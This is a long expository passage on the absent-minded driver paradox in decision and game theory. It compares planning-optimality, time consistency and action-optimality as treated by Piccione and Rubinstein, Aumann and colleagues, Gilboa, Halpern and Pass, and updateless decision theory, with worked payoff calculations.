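Not all forgetting has these effects. Piccione and Rubinstein show in Proposition 2 that a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent, provided that two conditions hold. The first is that there is no absentmindedness. The second concerns the agent's memory of chance events, and requires that whenever two paths to the same information set separate at a chance move, the agent has come through the same information sets on both.

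The condition allows an agent to forget her own moves. Suppose a player picks left or right, forgets her pick and picks again, with a payoff of 2 for right twice, 1 for left twice and 0 otherwise. The two paths to her second pick split at her own decision, so the condition on chance moves does not apply to them. If she plans to go left twice, she will abandon that plan when she reviews it at her first pick, because she can still switch to right for both. Going right twice is the only time-consistent plan, and it is also optimal.

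Example 2 violates the condition because the paths to the second choice separate at the coin toss, and one then passes through the information set where the player saw left while the other passes through the information set where she saw right. Example 6 also violates it, although the woman never knows how the coin landed. One path leads to the blue room through the red room, and the other leads straight to the blue room.

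The proof shows why the memory of chance matters. Suppose a plan is optimal in advance, but at some information set X the agent would rather switch to another plan. She can try to combine the two by following the old plan until she reaches X and switching there. Her beliefs at X match the probabilities of reaching its different points, so the combination would have been worth more in advance than the old plan if she could carry it out. She might be unable to if she can reach a later information set both through X and by a path that avoids X, because the combination could then require different actions at points she cannot tell apart.

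Without absentmindedness, randomizing never helps, so she can replace the combination with a pure strategy that is at least as good. Two such paths separate either at one of her own decisions or at a chance move. If they separate at her own decision, a pure strategy follows only one of them, so she never has to act on both. If they separate at a chance move, the condition ensures that X lies on both paths or on neither. The troublesome case therefore cannot arise, so she could have adopted the combination from the start, and the old plan was not optimal. In Example 2, this argument fails at the point where the player would have to name left after seeing left and right after seeing right.

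*Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002) later showed that the two are equivalent whenever the agent has A-loss recall, which means that everything she forgets traces back to forgetting her own actions. In any problem without this property, there are payoffs for which they are not equivalent. The driver's case therefore belongs to a larger class of problems where the equivalence can fail, though it is the only kind in which the agent may be reviewing the same decision for a second time.

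### A program that can replace itself

Aumann and colleagues accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but they see no paradox in this. Piccione and Rubinstein quote them as complaining that nobody has yet produced an "explicit scenario" that displays one, and compare this to demanding a real-life example of the barber in the logical paradox, who shaves exactly the people who never shave themselves. Piccione and Rubinstein think they have given such a scenario, if all it needs is a description of how the decision maker reasons. But if his reasoning must be derived from assumptions that guarantee consistent behaviour, the scenario will by definition contain no paradox.

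The comparison is clever but does not fully answer the complaint, because the barber's description contradicts itself, while a driver on a road with two exits could exist. Aumann and colleagues doubt that the driver has the power over his later turn that the calculation of 1.8 assumes he has. The same reply contains a better answer, in a variant of the paradox that makes this power explicit.

Suppose the driver has a program that takes the three payoffs and returns the rational probability of continuing. He runs it at every intersection. After it gives its answer, he can type Y to have the program carry it out, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some stated probability p\* at every intersection. One would expect a driver with a rational program to type Y whatever p\* is.

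Suppose the program returns the optimal 2/3 and the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection. He then assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first intersection, and the earlier formula applies. Typing Y is worth 1.6 and typing N is worth 1.6 + 1.2p\* − 1.8p\*², so N is worth more for every p\* between 0 and 2/3. If he maximizes his expected payoff, he will erase a program that gave him the best possible plan. With an offer of p\* = 1/3, he expects to gain 0.2.

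The only program he would never want to erase is one that returns 4/9, the time-consistent probability of continuing. (Piccione and Rubinstein give 5/9 here, but that is the probability of exiting, as they state correctly earlier in the article.) They add that it is easy to devise another test that this program fails. For example, if someone offered the driver a replacement while he was still in the bar, he would exchange 4/9 for 2/3.

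This variant removes one objection to replanning on the road. The objection is that a driver who remembered at the second intersection that he had changed his plan would know he had already passed an exit, so he would no longer be absent-minded. In this variant he doesn't need to remember the change, because the new program runs by itself, so his choice at one intersection also controls what happens at the next.

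But the variant doesn't show that typing N is a good idea. A driver disposed to type N will do so at the first intersection and never see the question again. If he knows this, he can infer from being asked that he is at the first intersection, where accepting p\* = 1/3 lowers his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1. The calculated expected payoff of 1.8 depends on his having typed Y before, under the same circumstances in which he is now about to type N. So the reasoning is circular, as in the coinless version, even though the driver now has a coin and full control over what comes next.

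### What the standard model leaves open

Piccione and Rubinstein draw a conclusion about the model rather than about how the driver should act. The game tree doesn't show whether he makes his decisions in the bar or on the road, or whether a decision at one intersection can bind him at the next. With perfect recall, these details don't affect what a rational agent does, so game theorists could leave them out. They do affect what the absent-minded driver should do. If an information set is only a place where he carries out a plan, he should continue with probability 2/3. If he chooses a rule there for the rest of the drive, the only rule he won't want to replace is to continue with probability 4/9.

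Piccione and Rubinstein suspect that the example caused such a stir because game theorists tend to believe that the game tree is the correct way to represent any strategic situation, and economists tend to leave out the procedures by which people reach decisions. Aumann and colleagues had described control over the later turn as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is no less mysterious for a driver to believe that changing his mind now has no bearing on what he will do when he faces the same circumstances again.

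Piccione and Rubinstein also suggest that one could resolve the conflict by giving up the rule of maximizing expected payoff in cases like this one. Much of the modern case for that rule rests on Leonard Savage's theory of decision, which requires a state of the world to be independent of what the agent does. "Being at the second intersection" is not such a state, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first, and he uses the same strategy at both. On this view, the driver's calculation at the intersection applies the rule where Savage's conditions do not hold. Piccione and Rubinstein leave this as a possibility and say they have no firm view about the resolution.

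They had some support from other contributors to the debate. Barton Lipman proposed an approach in which the driver assumes that whatever strategy he picks at an intersection will apply there and at every later one, which again leads to 4/9. In *More Absentmindedness*, Lipman (1997) objected that much of the discussion took for granted "one true way to model the perceptions of an agent with imperfect recall". He was defending the use of several models, not 4/9 in particular. Lipman also thought that Gilboa's argument, which gave 2/3, was essentially the same as that of Aumann and colleagues, and that it clearly resolved one of the puzzles about the driver's expected payoff.

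The game theorist Ken Binmore argued in 1996 that a strategy other than the best advance plan could be reasonable. Piccione and Rubinstein report, and share, his view that the right way to proceed will remain mysterious "until we have satisfactory algorithmic models of the players ...". Such a model would have to specify what the driver stores, when he computes his answer, and whether his answer at one intersection can overwrite the instruction he will follow at the next. Their program with its Y and N is a small step in this direction, since it specifies what the driver can change but not what he should infer from being asked.

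## The view that the driver controls only the turn in front of him

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver comes to doubt his plan because he looks for the continue probability that would be best from now on, at this intersection and any later one. Aumann and colleagues reply that he has no such choice. Piccione and Rubinstein quote them as writing that a driver at one intersection can determine his action only there, and not at the other, "where he isn't". In Aumann and colleagues' view, controlling the later turn from the earlier one would take wizardry. They add that whatever reasoning holds at one intersection must also hold at the other, and that the driver is aware of this.

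The driver controls only his choice at the current intersection, so he decides whether to exit or continue there while taking his behaviour at the other intersection as given. Because he reasons the same way at both, he cannot expect to do something at the other intersection that he would reject at the current one. A strategy is *action-optimal* if, when he expects to follow it at the other intersection, he has no reason to depart from it at the current one.

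Piccione and Rubinstein described the same test in their original paper, calling it modified multiself consistency, and they credit discussions with Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson for helping shape it. The idea goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, who in the 1950s analysed a person with changing tastes as a series of selves, each of which chooses only its own action. Piccione and Rubinstein consider this one possible reading of the driver's problem, while Aumann and colleagues think it is the only correct one. In an early version of their abstract, they called the original analysis "unsound", which they later softened to "questionable".

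### The value of a single turn

Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability q at the other intersection, whether it lies ahead or behind. As before, he then assigns probability 1/(1 + q) to being at the first intersection and q/(1 + q) to being at the second.

If he exits, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so exiting is worth

4q/(1 + q).

If he continues from the first intersection, he comes to the second, where he will exit with probability 1 − q and continue with probability q. That is worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. If he continues from the second intersection, he gets 1. Weighting the two cases by his beliefs makes continuing worth

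(4 − 3q + q)/(1 + q) = (4 − 2q)/(1 + q).

The gain from continuing instead of exiting is the difference between these values, (4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

| Continue probability at the other intersection (q) | Belief in the first intersection | Value of exiting here | Value of continuing here | Gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4/9 | 0.69 | 1.23 | 2.15 | 0.92 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
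| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

If q is below 2/3, he should continue for certain, and if it is above 2/3, he should exit for certain. In both cases, his choice at this intersection differs from how he expects to act at the other. The two agree only at q = 2/3, where both actions are worth 1.6 and he is willing to toss his coin. The best plan made in the bar therefore passes the test. The rule of continuing with probability 4/9, the only one that passed when he could replan the whole drive, now fails because continuing would be worth 0.92 more than exiting.

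The agreement with the plan does not depend on the particular payoffs. The expression 4 − 6q is the slope of the planning payoff, 4q − 3q². If the driver raised his continue probability slightly at both intersections, the payoff he calculates in the bar would change by the sum of the effects at the two intersections, each weighted by the probability that he reaches it. On the road, he adds the same two weighted effects and divides the sum by 1 + q, the average number of intersections he visits in a drive. Because 1 + q is positive, dividing by it does not change the value of q at which the sum is zero.

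Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the driver has no reason to deviate from the plan only if he assigns a probability of exactly 3/5 to being at the first intersection. If he assigned 2/3 instead, continuing would be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would continue.

### Why he would toss the coin at all

At q = 2/3 the driver has no reason either to change his plan or to keep it, because exiting, continuing and randomizing with any probability are all worth 1.6. *absent minded driver dilemma*, a LessWrong article, questions how this indifference is supposed to produce the answer 2/3. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in a draft, *The Absentminded Driver* (2008), that the reasoning is circular. A driver who is indifferent at this intersection ought to know that he will be equally indifferent at the other, so he has no grounds for being certain that he continues there with probability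 2/3. If he suspects any other number, he should exit for certain or continue for certain.

Game theorists accept the same difficulty in ordinary games. In one such game, two players each show heads or tails, and one wants a match while the other wants a mismatch. If one player tosses a fair coin, the other does equally well showing heads or tails. In equilibrium, both still toss fair coins. Their beliefs and actions are consistent with each other, but neither player has a motive to choose those exact odds.

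The driver is better placed than those players because the plan he made at the bar specifies the probability of continuing. He continues with probability 2/3 because he planned to, and the calculation on the road only confirms that no single departure from the plan would help. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), who defend the view, summarize it similarly in *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note about beliefs on the road, where they write that "one should do what one planned to do". Action-optimality is then a way to check a plan and does not have to generate one.

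Used as a test of strategies, this view does not help a driver with a limited choice of random devices. Suppose he has only two coins, which land on "continue" with probabilities 1/2 and 3/4, and time for a single toss at each intersection. If he expects to use the first coin at the other intersection, continuing is better at this one, so he prefers the second coin. If he expects to use the second coin there, exiting is better here, so he prefers the first. Neither coin passes the test, although the expected payoff calculated in the bar is 1.3125 for the second coin and 1.25 for the first. Schwarz objects more generally that the test does not rank the coins that fail it.

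He also mistakenly claims that no coin would pass if the first exit led to a second motel worth 1. The planning payoff would then be 1 + 3p − 3p², and p = 1/2 passes.

A driver who cannot randomize is in the same position, since neither always exiting nor always continuing is action-optimal. Aumann and colleagues speculated that everyone would agree that this case is "not particularly interesting". Piccione and Rubinstein disagree, and their objection is reasonable, since a theory of what to do at an intersection should provide some guidance for this driver too.

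### Every best plan passes, and some worse plans do too

An agent who can randomize freely always has a strategy that is modified multiself consistent. Piccione and Rubinstein prove in Proposition 3 that every optimal strategy meets this condition in all the decision problems they consider, with or without absentmindedness.

The slope argument carries over to the general case. If an optimal strategy sometimes takes action a at an information set it reaches, we can shift a very small amount of probability from a to another action a′ at every visit to that set. The payoff judged in advance then changes by the product of that amount, the average number of visits and the gain from taking a′ instead of a at a single visit. Because the strategy is optimal, this change cannot be positive, so the gain cannot be positive either.

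The converse does not hold, because a plan that cannot be improved by changing one action can sometimes be improved by changing two. In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3, a player picks a side twice and forgets her first pick. With the earlier payoffs of 2 for right twice and 1 for left twice, suppose she plans to go left twice. At her first pick she expects to go left later, so going right now would leave her with 0. At her second pick she believes that she went left, so going right would again give her 0. She therefore keeps to the plan and gets 1, although going right twice would have given her 2.

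She could do even worse and still pass the test. If she goes left with probability 2/3 at each choice, both actions give her an expected payoff of 2/3 every time, so no single change helps. Her overall expected payoff is also 2/3, which is less than she gets from going left both times.

She would abandon the plan of going left twice if she could revise both choices at once, so limiting an agent's control to the current choice has a drawback as well as a benefit. It blocks the calculation that would lead the absent-minded driver to abandon the best plan, but it also blocks calculations that would correctly lead an agent to abandon a bad one.

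Proposition 3 also relies on the usual assumption that information sets partition the decision points, so that if the agent confuses one point with another, he also confuses the second with the first. People's confusion can be one-sided, though. A driver might always recognize the first intersection, yet be unsure at the second which one he has reached. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops the assumption and constructs a case in which a planning-optimal strategy is not action-optimal. He also shows that, without the assumption, an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

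### Three intersections and three answers

Aumann and colleagues faced the problem of surplus answers in an example of their own, which adds a third intersection to the driver's road. The first exit is worth 7, the second 0 and the third 22, and driving past all of them is worth 2. The driver cannot tell any of the three apart. If he continues with probability p at each, his expected payoff is

7(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

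The slope, −7 + 44p − 60p², is zero at p = 7/30 and p = 1/2, so both values are action-optimal. The value p = 0 is also action-optimal, because a driver who always exits must be at the first intersection, where exiting gives him 7. If he continued, he would exit at the second intersection and get 0.

| Action-optimal continue probability | Expected payoff judged in advance | Expected payoff judged at an intersection |
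|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7/30 | 6.31 | 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 7.14 |

The middle value, 7/30, counts as optimal under this view even though the planning payoff has a local minimum there. Any small change of plan, up or down, would raise the payoff. The value passes because the payoff curve is flat at that point, and a test of single actions cannot distinguish a minimum from a maximum.

The main difficulty arises with p = 1/2. In the bar, always exiting is better, with an expected payoff of 7 against 6.5. On the road, a driver who follows p = 1/2 visits the three intersections in the proportions 4 : 2 : 1, and his expected payoffs from them are 6.5, 6 and 12. The weighted average is 50/7, or about 7.14, which is more than 7. If he judges by what he expects once he is driving, p = 1/2 seems better than always exiting.

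Aumann and colleagues argue that the driver cannot choose among the three values of p on the road. When a game between several people has more than one equilibrium, the players need a custom or prior agreement to settle on the same one. The driver must likewise coordinate his separate visits, and because he is absent-minded, "coordination can take place only before he starts out". In the bar he should choose p = 0. If he chose one of the other two values by mistake, he should follow it on the road, since changing his choice at one intersection alone would not help him. If he chose nothing, or a value other than these three, he will have to think hard at the intersection about what to do.

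In *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer dadadarren (2021) finds this answer ad hoc. Even separate people who cannot talk to each other may well settle on the equilibrium with the highest payoff, so it is unclear why one man could not do the same. The calculation on the road also seems unnecessary, because the planning-optimal strategy always passes its test and the driver should choose that strategy whatever its value at the intersection.

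A better reason to ignore the 50/7 is that it applies only to a driver who has been following p = 1/2 all along and may therefore have reached the third intersection. A driver who planned to exit knows that he is at the first. Switching to p = 1/2 from there on would lower his expected payoff from 7 to 6.5, so he can never get 50/7 by switching.

The average is also taken over visits, although the driver is paid once per drive. JBlack, commenting on dadadarren's post, shows the difference with an example of 1,000 intersections, where the first exit pays 100, the second nothing and every later one 101. A driver who always exits gets 100. If he exits with probability 0.02 each time, he averages 99 per drive but 100.92 per intersection visited, because the drives that end well are mostly long and are counted many times. The second figure would matter if a lottery assigned a different driver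 to each intersection and each of them collected the car's final payoff, but a single driver collects it only once.

### The driver as two people

Gilboa takes the separation between visits further by building it into the game tree. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, he argues that the paradox comes from a way of modelling decisions that violates basic, though often implicit, foundations of decision theory. He instead replaces the driver with two agents who share the driver's payoffs. Each is equally likely to act first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. Each agent acts at most once, so no path passes through the same information set twice.

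Let the agents continue with probabilities a and b. Half the time the first agent meets the first intersection and half the time the second agent does, so the expected payoff is

½(4a − 3ab) + ½(4b − 3ab) = 2a + 2b − 3ab.

If both agents continue with the same probability p, the expected payoff is 4p − 3p², as in the driver's original problem. If the second agent continues with probability b, the first gains from continuing more often when 2 − 3b is positive and from exiting more often when it is negative. The agents can therefore both randomize in equilibrium only if each continues with probability 2/3.

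Gilboa's game also makes the beliefs easier to understand. If an agent is called on to act and the partner continues with probability q, the agent is at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + q), by ordinary conditional probability. When both use 2/3, the agent expects 4/3 before the drive and 1.6 when called. The expectation rises because being called rules out the possibility, which had probability 1/6, that the partner would go first and take the disastrous exit. The agent is called with probability 5/6, and 5/6 times 1.6 is the original 4/3. The driver's expectation also rises from 4/3 to 1.6, but he was certain from the start that he would come to an intersection, so the same explanation does not apply to him.

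The game has other equilibria that the driver's problem lacks. If one agent always continues and the other always exits, neither gains by changing. When the agent who continues comes first, the car gets home for a payoff of 4, and when the other comes first, it ends in the disastrous area for a payoff of 0. The average is 2, above the driver's maximum of 4/3.

The driver cannot bring this about, because he would have to know at each intersection which of the two agents he was. A haulage firm could easily do it, even if headquarters didn't know which employee would stand at which intersection, by writing "continue" in one set of instructions and "exit" in the other and handing them out at random. The two-agent game therefore describes such a firm better than it describes the driver. To apply it to the driver, one must count only solutions in which both agents behave alike.

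Piccione and Rubinstein object to Gilboa's game itself as well as to its extra equilibria. They think it matches neither the physical situation nor anything a driver would plausibly have in mind, since nobody on a highway thinks of himself as two selves, equally likely to go first, each taking the other "as absolutely given". They also complain that describing the driver as separate agents rules out, by definition, the possibility that he controls his later turn, which was the point in dispute. Gilboa's tree is a consistent way to state the assumption that he has no such control, but it can't be used to argue for that assumption.

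### Which later orders the driver can change

There are other possibilities besides controlling one action and controlling all later ones. A rule that lets an agent change only the present action is too strict even for someone with a perfect memory. Suppose a woman can stop for a payoff of 1 or go on to a second choice between 2 and 0. She plans to stop, and to take 0 if she ever reaches the second choice. If she can change only her present action, going on would lead to 0, so she stops. This is absurd, because nothing prevents her from going on and then taking 2.

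Battigalli's weaker test for Example 2 avoids this because it holds an agent to her original plan only at later information sets she could have reached by following it. If the woman arrives at the second choice, she can tell that she has abandoned the plan, so its instruction to take 0 no longer binds her.

Battigalli calls a plan that survives this test *constrained time consistent*. He proves that this is equivalent to ordinary time consistency for agents with perfect recall. For the driver, it gives the same result as action-optimality. Every plan takes him to his only information set, so there are no unreached information sets where he could revise the plan, and he can change only the present turn.

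The test is stronger than action-optimality, but an inferior plan can still pass it, as a variant of Example 2 shows. A woman can take 3 for certain or enter a gamble in which she sees a coin send her left or right. She can then stop for 2, or go on and name the side she was sent to, which she will have forgotten by then. A correct answer pays 5 on the left or 6 on the right, and a wrong answer pays nothing. Her best plan is to gamble, stop if she is sent left, and go on and name right if she is sent right, which averages 4.

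Suppose she has instead planned to go on from the left, stop on the right, and name left, which averages 3.5. On the right she would like to go on and name right for 6. But under her plan she reaches the point where she names the side only from the left, so when she gets there she will assume that she came from the left, name left and lose her 2. She therefore stops and keeps to the inferior plan.

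In analysing the absent-minded driver, Battigalli holds the driver's choice at the other visit fixed because game theorists usually evaluate deviations this way. He offers no new argument for the assumption and refers readers to Aumann and colleagues and to Gilboa for its defence.

### Drivers with opponents

Action-optimality is useful in games with several players, where ordinary equilibria can fail to exist. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, illustrate this with an absent-minded driver who is fleeing from a policeman. She can leave the highway at either of two exits or stay on it. He waits either at the first exit or on the highway. A camera at the second exit means he catches her if she leaves there. If she escapes, she gets 1 and he loses 1. If she doesn't, she gets 0.

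If she continues with probability p and he waits at the first exit with probability r, she escapes with probability

p²r + (1 − p)(1 − r).

This curve bends upward in p whenever r is above 0, so its highest point is at one end. When r is 0, she does best to exit. Her best reply is therefore either to exit every time or to continue every time. But if he knows which she will do, he will wait in the right place, and she will then want to switch, so no pair of behavioral strategies is an equilibrium.

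Lambert and colleagues define an equilibrium by requiring that no player would prefer another action at the present visit, rather than another strategy. Drawing on Gilboa's comment, they convert the game into one in which separate agents act at separate visits, which lets them use the standard theory of games with perfect recall. They prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. They also define stricter versions, including one that must be robust to small mistakes by the players, and prove that every finite game has those too. With perfect recall, all these notions reduce to the standard ones.

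In one equilibrium of the basic version, the fleeing driver continues with probability 0.618 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.447. She is indifferent between exiting and continuing at each visit, and she escapes 38% of the time. Against the same policeman, she would escape 55% of the time by always exiting and 45% of the time by always continuing. Her equilibrium strategy is the worst continue probability she could have picked, because her chance of escape, plotted against that probability, is an upward-bending curve with its lowest point at 0.618.

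The game has one other equilibrium of this kind, in which she always exits, he always waits there, and she never escapes. Continuing once would not save her, because she expects to leave at the second exit, which is under the camera.

In both cases she could do better against this policeman by changing her behaviour at both intersections together. He would then respond, and the two would never settle on their strategies, which is why the game has no ordinary equilibrium. Lambert and colleagues get a prediction for every game by assuming that she cannot change both at once. They find this assumption appealing but place it at one extreme, where a player can predict her later decisions but has no power over them. At the other extreme they place mixed strategies with the traditional notion of equilibrium, which give the player full power to plan. They concede that their own notions may be less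 relevant when a player plausibly has more control over her later actions, and consider them especially suited to organizations whose members cannot coordinate.

### Whether two visits are two agents

The strongest objection to this view is that it treats the driver as an organization rather than as one person. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what entitles a rational decision maker to behave "as if composed of independent agents". The same man makes both visits, with the same memory, evidence and habits of thought.

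Aumann and colleagues themselves insist that the driver knows he will reason identically at both intersections, which complicates their position. To evaluate exiting, he supposes that he exits at his current intersection but still follows the plan at the other, continuing with probability 2/3. He is therefore imagining a situation that he believes will not occur.

They argue that this is how one evaluates any deviation. A player in equilibrium expects everyone, herself included, to follow the equilibrium, but she still has to ask what would happen if she alone did something else. Piccione and Rubinstein note that the driver randomizes identically at both intersections in equilibrium, but may behave differently at the two if he deviates. This supposition is coherent because turning at one intersection does not cause him to turn at the other. Causal decision theory generalizes this approach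 by judging an act only by what it causes.

How natural it is to suppose that the driver controls only the turn in front of him depends on what would make him deviate. If his hand slips on the wheel, only that turn changes. If an argument convinces him that exiting is better, he should expect it to convince him at both intersections. The action-optimality calculation treats a change of mind as if it were a slip. That may be enough to test whether he has any reason to depart from a given plan. It is less satisfactory for a driver who is still trying to work out a plan, because he will reach the same conclusions at both intersections.

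Piccione and Rubinstein found "some intuitive appeal" both in holding the driver's choice at the other visit fixed, which gives 2/3, and in assuming that he will make the same choice at later visits, which gives 4/9. They thought neither assumption universally valid. The second ignores earlier visits, although a driver who will reason the same way at the next intersection presumably also did so at the previous one.

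## The view that the driver should choose a plan and not reopen it

On this view, the driver chooses a rule for the whole drive, and a rule should be judged by its expected payoff from the start. If he continues at each intersection with probability p, that payoff is 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3, so he doesn't need to justify the choice again on the road. Aumann and colleagues have him calculate at the intersection, but the result leaves him indifferent between exiting and continuing, and he continues with probability 2/3 only because he planned to. It is then unclear why he should calculate anything there.

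Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan the normative rule, but they think it means disregarding a calculation that looks correct. Defenders of the plan therefore need to explain what is wrong with that calculation or why it doesn't apply to the driver. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern limits when the driver may reconsider, and he later developed a theory with Rafael Pass in which players commit to their strategies and do not reconsider. Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about decision theory for artificial agents, would let the driver reconsider as often as he likes, as long as he always asks which rule is best for the whole drive.

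### Reconsidering only at the first arrival

As Piccione and Rubinstein describe the proposal in Halpern's *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997), the driver makes a plan in the bar and may replace it only the first time he reaches the information set. The whole drive is still ahead of him then, so continuing with probability p at each intersection gives an expected payoff of 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3. If he cannot randomize, he continues, because always continuing gives him 1 and always exiting gives him 0. If he has the program that returns 2/3 and asks him to type Y or N, he types Y to keep 2/3, whatever replacement it offers. Halpern identified a class of problems, including the driver's, in which the decision maker would keep a plan under this rule exactly when the plan is optimal.

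Piccione and Rubinstein find the proposal hard to make sense of, because the driver cannot tell which arrival is his first. As a possible rationale, they suggest that if he wants to change his plan, he might infer that this is his first opportunity, since he would already have made the change at an earlier one. But then he should also consider what follows from not wanting to change it. If he reviews the plan and confirms it, he would have confirmed it at the first intersection too and may well have driven on, so he has no reason to rule out being at the second.

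The philosopher Silvia Milano and the economist Andrés Perea object that assuming the driver is certain he is at the first intersection removes the problem instead of solving it. The driver would also often be wrong, since two in five arrivals are at the second intersection if he continues with probability p = 2/3.

A better defence does not need this certainty. As in the variant with the program, a driver who switches from 2/3 to 1/3 whenever he reaches an intersection does so at the first one on every drive, so his expected payoff is 1, not the 1.8 he calculated on the road. He would gain 1 by switching for the first time at the second intersection, but by then he will always have switched at the first. He can work this out without knowing which intersection he is at.

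### Beliefs about the drive instead of the place

*Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) applies the idea to games with any number of players. It starts from *sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982 for players with perfect recall. Their definition requires each player's strategy to be the best one from every information set onwards, given the player's beliefs there, even at information sets that the players don't expect to reach. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. Under this definition, the driver's game has no sequential equilibrium if he assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first intersection. Halpern and Pass instead have players commit, before the game, to strategies that remain optimal at every information set.

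Halpern and Pass also change what the beliefs mean. Normally, a belief gives each point in an information set the probability of *being* there, so the probabilities add up to 1. They instead use the probability of *reaching* the point at some time, given that play reaches the set. Under the best plan, this is 1 for the first intersection and 2/3 for the second. The sum, 5/3, can exceed 1 because one drive can reach both intersections.

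They require only that the probabilities of the earliest points in an information set add up to 1. A point is earliest if no other point in the set comes before it on its path. Halpern called these points the *upper frontier* of the set. The driver's upper frontier contains only the first intersection. Without absentmindedness, every point is on the frontier, so this is the usual requirement that the probabilities of all points in the set add up to 1.

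Halpern and Pass evaluate a strategy at an information set by starting at the frontier, where each path first enters the set, and following each path to its end. Each drive therefore counts once, and the driver's expected payoff at the intersection is 4p − 3p², the same as in the bar.

This partly answers the question about the second intersection, because the driver doesn't rule out reaching it, and the 1 for the first intersection means only that every drive gets there. But these numbers aren't probabilities about where he is now, so if a passenger asks how likely it is that they have already passed an exit, neither 1 nor 2/3 is the answer. Halpern and Pass have replaced the question of his location with one that causes no trouble. That is reasonable for judging a plan in advance, but it doesn't answer Milano and Perea's complaint for a driver who wants to know what to believe at the intersection.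 In an earlier version, Halpern and Pass (2016) concede that their notion departs from the usual intuition, in which players ask at each information set whether they are doing the right thing.

Commitment also limits which changes of plan are allowed. In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2, the best plan tells the player to stop if the coin sends her left, but once there she would rather go on and name left. Halpern and Pass do not allow this change, because she may also face the naming choice after the coin sends her right, and naming left would then lower her payoff.

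This restriction preserves the best plan, but on its own it also preserves a worse one. Suppose she plans to go on from the left, stop on the right and name left, which averages 2.5. On either side she can change whether she goes on, but not which side she names, so she cannot improve the plan. Halpern and Pass therefore also test changes at several information sets together. She always passes through the left or the right before naming a side, so a change at both can include the name, which rules out the worse plan. With this addition, every finite game has an equilibrium of their kind, and for an agent with no opponents only optimal plans qualify, whereas action-optimality also admits plans that are not optimal.

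It is less clear what commitment means for someone who has already broken her plan. In an example from Halpern and Pass, a woman can go left for a payoff of 2 or go right. Going right takes her to a second choice, which she recognizes, where she can stop for 1 or go on. If she goes on, she reaches a third choice that she can't distinguish from the first, but where left pays 0 and right pays 1.5. She planned to go left, but finds herself at the second choice, so she must have gone right.

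Halpern and Pass treat this as a mistake and assume that she will keep to her plan from now on, so going on would lead to 0 and she should stop. Under the otherwise similar theory of John Hillas and Dmitriy Kvasov, as Halpern and Pass understand it, she concludes that her plan is to go right, which makes going on worth 1.5. Which answer is better seems to depend on whether she slipped in carrying out her plan or had been wrong about what it was.

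### When the chance to reconsider comes at random

Halpern and Pass allow for reconsideration, but argue that it creates a different game, which one can write down and solve in advance. Suppose that at each intersection there is a small probability ε that someone taps the driver on the shoulder and lets him choose a new probability of continuing for the rest of the drive. This happens at most once, and he remembers it. He therefore has two information sets, one for intersections where he has not yet been tapped and one for intersections where he has been tapped, either there or earlier.

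Let q be his continue probability without a tap and r his continue probability after one. A tap at the first intersection has probability ε and leaves him with an expected payoff of 4r − 3r². A tap at the second has probability (1 − ε)qε, since he must first drive on without a tap, and leaves him with 4 − 3r. When ε is very small, the second case is about q times as likely as the first, so he should choose r to maximize

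(4r − 3r²) + q(4 − 3r).

The best value is r = 2/3 − q/2, the same value Piccione and Rubinstein's driver wanted at the intersection. As ε approaches 0, the best plan approaches q = 2/3 and r = 1/3. Halpern and Pass see no inconsistency here, because the two numbers belong to different information sets and the driver can choose both in the bar.

With a larger ε, the possibility of a tap also affects what he does without one. If ε is 0.1, the best values are about q = 0.72 and r = 0.34. He continues more often when nobody taps him because he will exit more often after a tap. His expected payoff is about 1.37, a little above the 4/3 he could get without taps, because a tap lets him behave differently at the two intersections.

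Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation is therefore correct for a driver who gets a random chance to reconsider and can commit to the new rule. It is wrong for one who reconsiders because he has reached an intersection, since that happens at the first intersection every time. The only possible prompt described in the original story is his arrival at an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein could reply that people do have doubts at unpredictable moments, and that the game tree doesn't specify when. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their model relies on many assumptions, including a uniform ε and a single opportunity to reconsider.

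### Computing the best policy on the road

Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* in 2009. An agent normally updates its beliefs on what it observes and then picks the best action. An updateless agent instead considers every rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, and picks the one with the highest expected payoff under the probabilities it had before observing anything. It then takes the action that this rule assigns to what it has observed.

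The driver makes the same observation at both intersections. If he has a source of random digits, the digits are part of what he observes, and any rule that makes him exit for one third of the possible strings is optimal. As Scott Garrabrant notes in a comment on *extensiveform games as a model of udt*, the driver gains only if the draws at the two intersections are independent. He never has to calculate the probability that he is at the first intersection.

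Yudkowsky argues for this view in *absent minded driver dilemma*. He finds it strange that the reasonable choice could differ from the optimal policy, or that finding that policy should take a different line of reasoning. He adds that simplicity is a virtue in a theory of rational choice, though not the only one. He also notes that the problem comes entirely from the driver himself. Many of the puzzles that motivated such theories involve another being who predicts what the agent will do, but here only the driver's poor memory links the two choices.

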